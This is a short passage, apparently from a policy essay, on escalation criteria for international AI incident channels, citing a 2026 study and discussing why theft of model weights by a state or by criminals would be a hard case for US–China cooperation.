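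The incident channel also needs rules for when to use it. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for deciding when an incident should go beyond one country's authorities, and proposed a common set that each government could apply under its own laws. Theft would be a hard case. If the United States believed that China had stolen a model's weights, it would gain little by reporting the loss to Beijing and might reveal how it had learned of the theft. If criminals had stolen them, both governments would have reason to search for the copy, but whichever found it first would also have reason to keep it.
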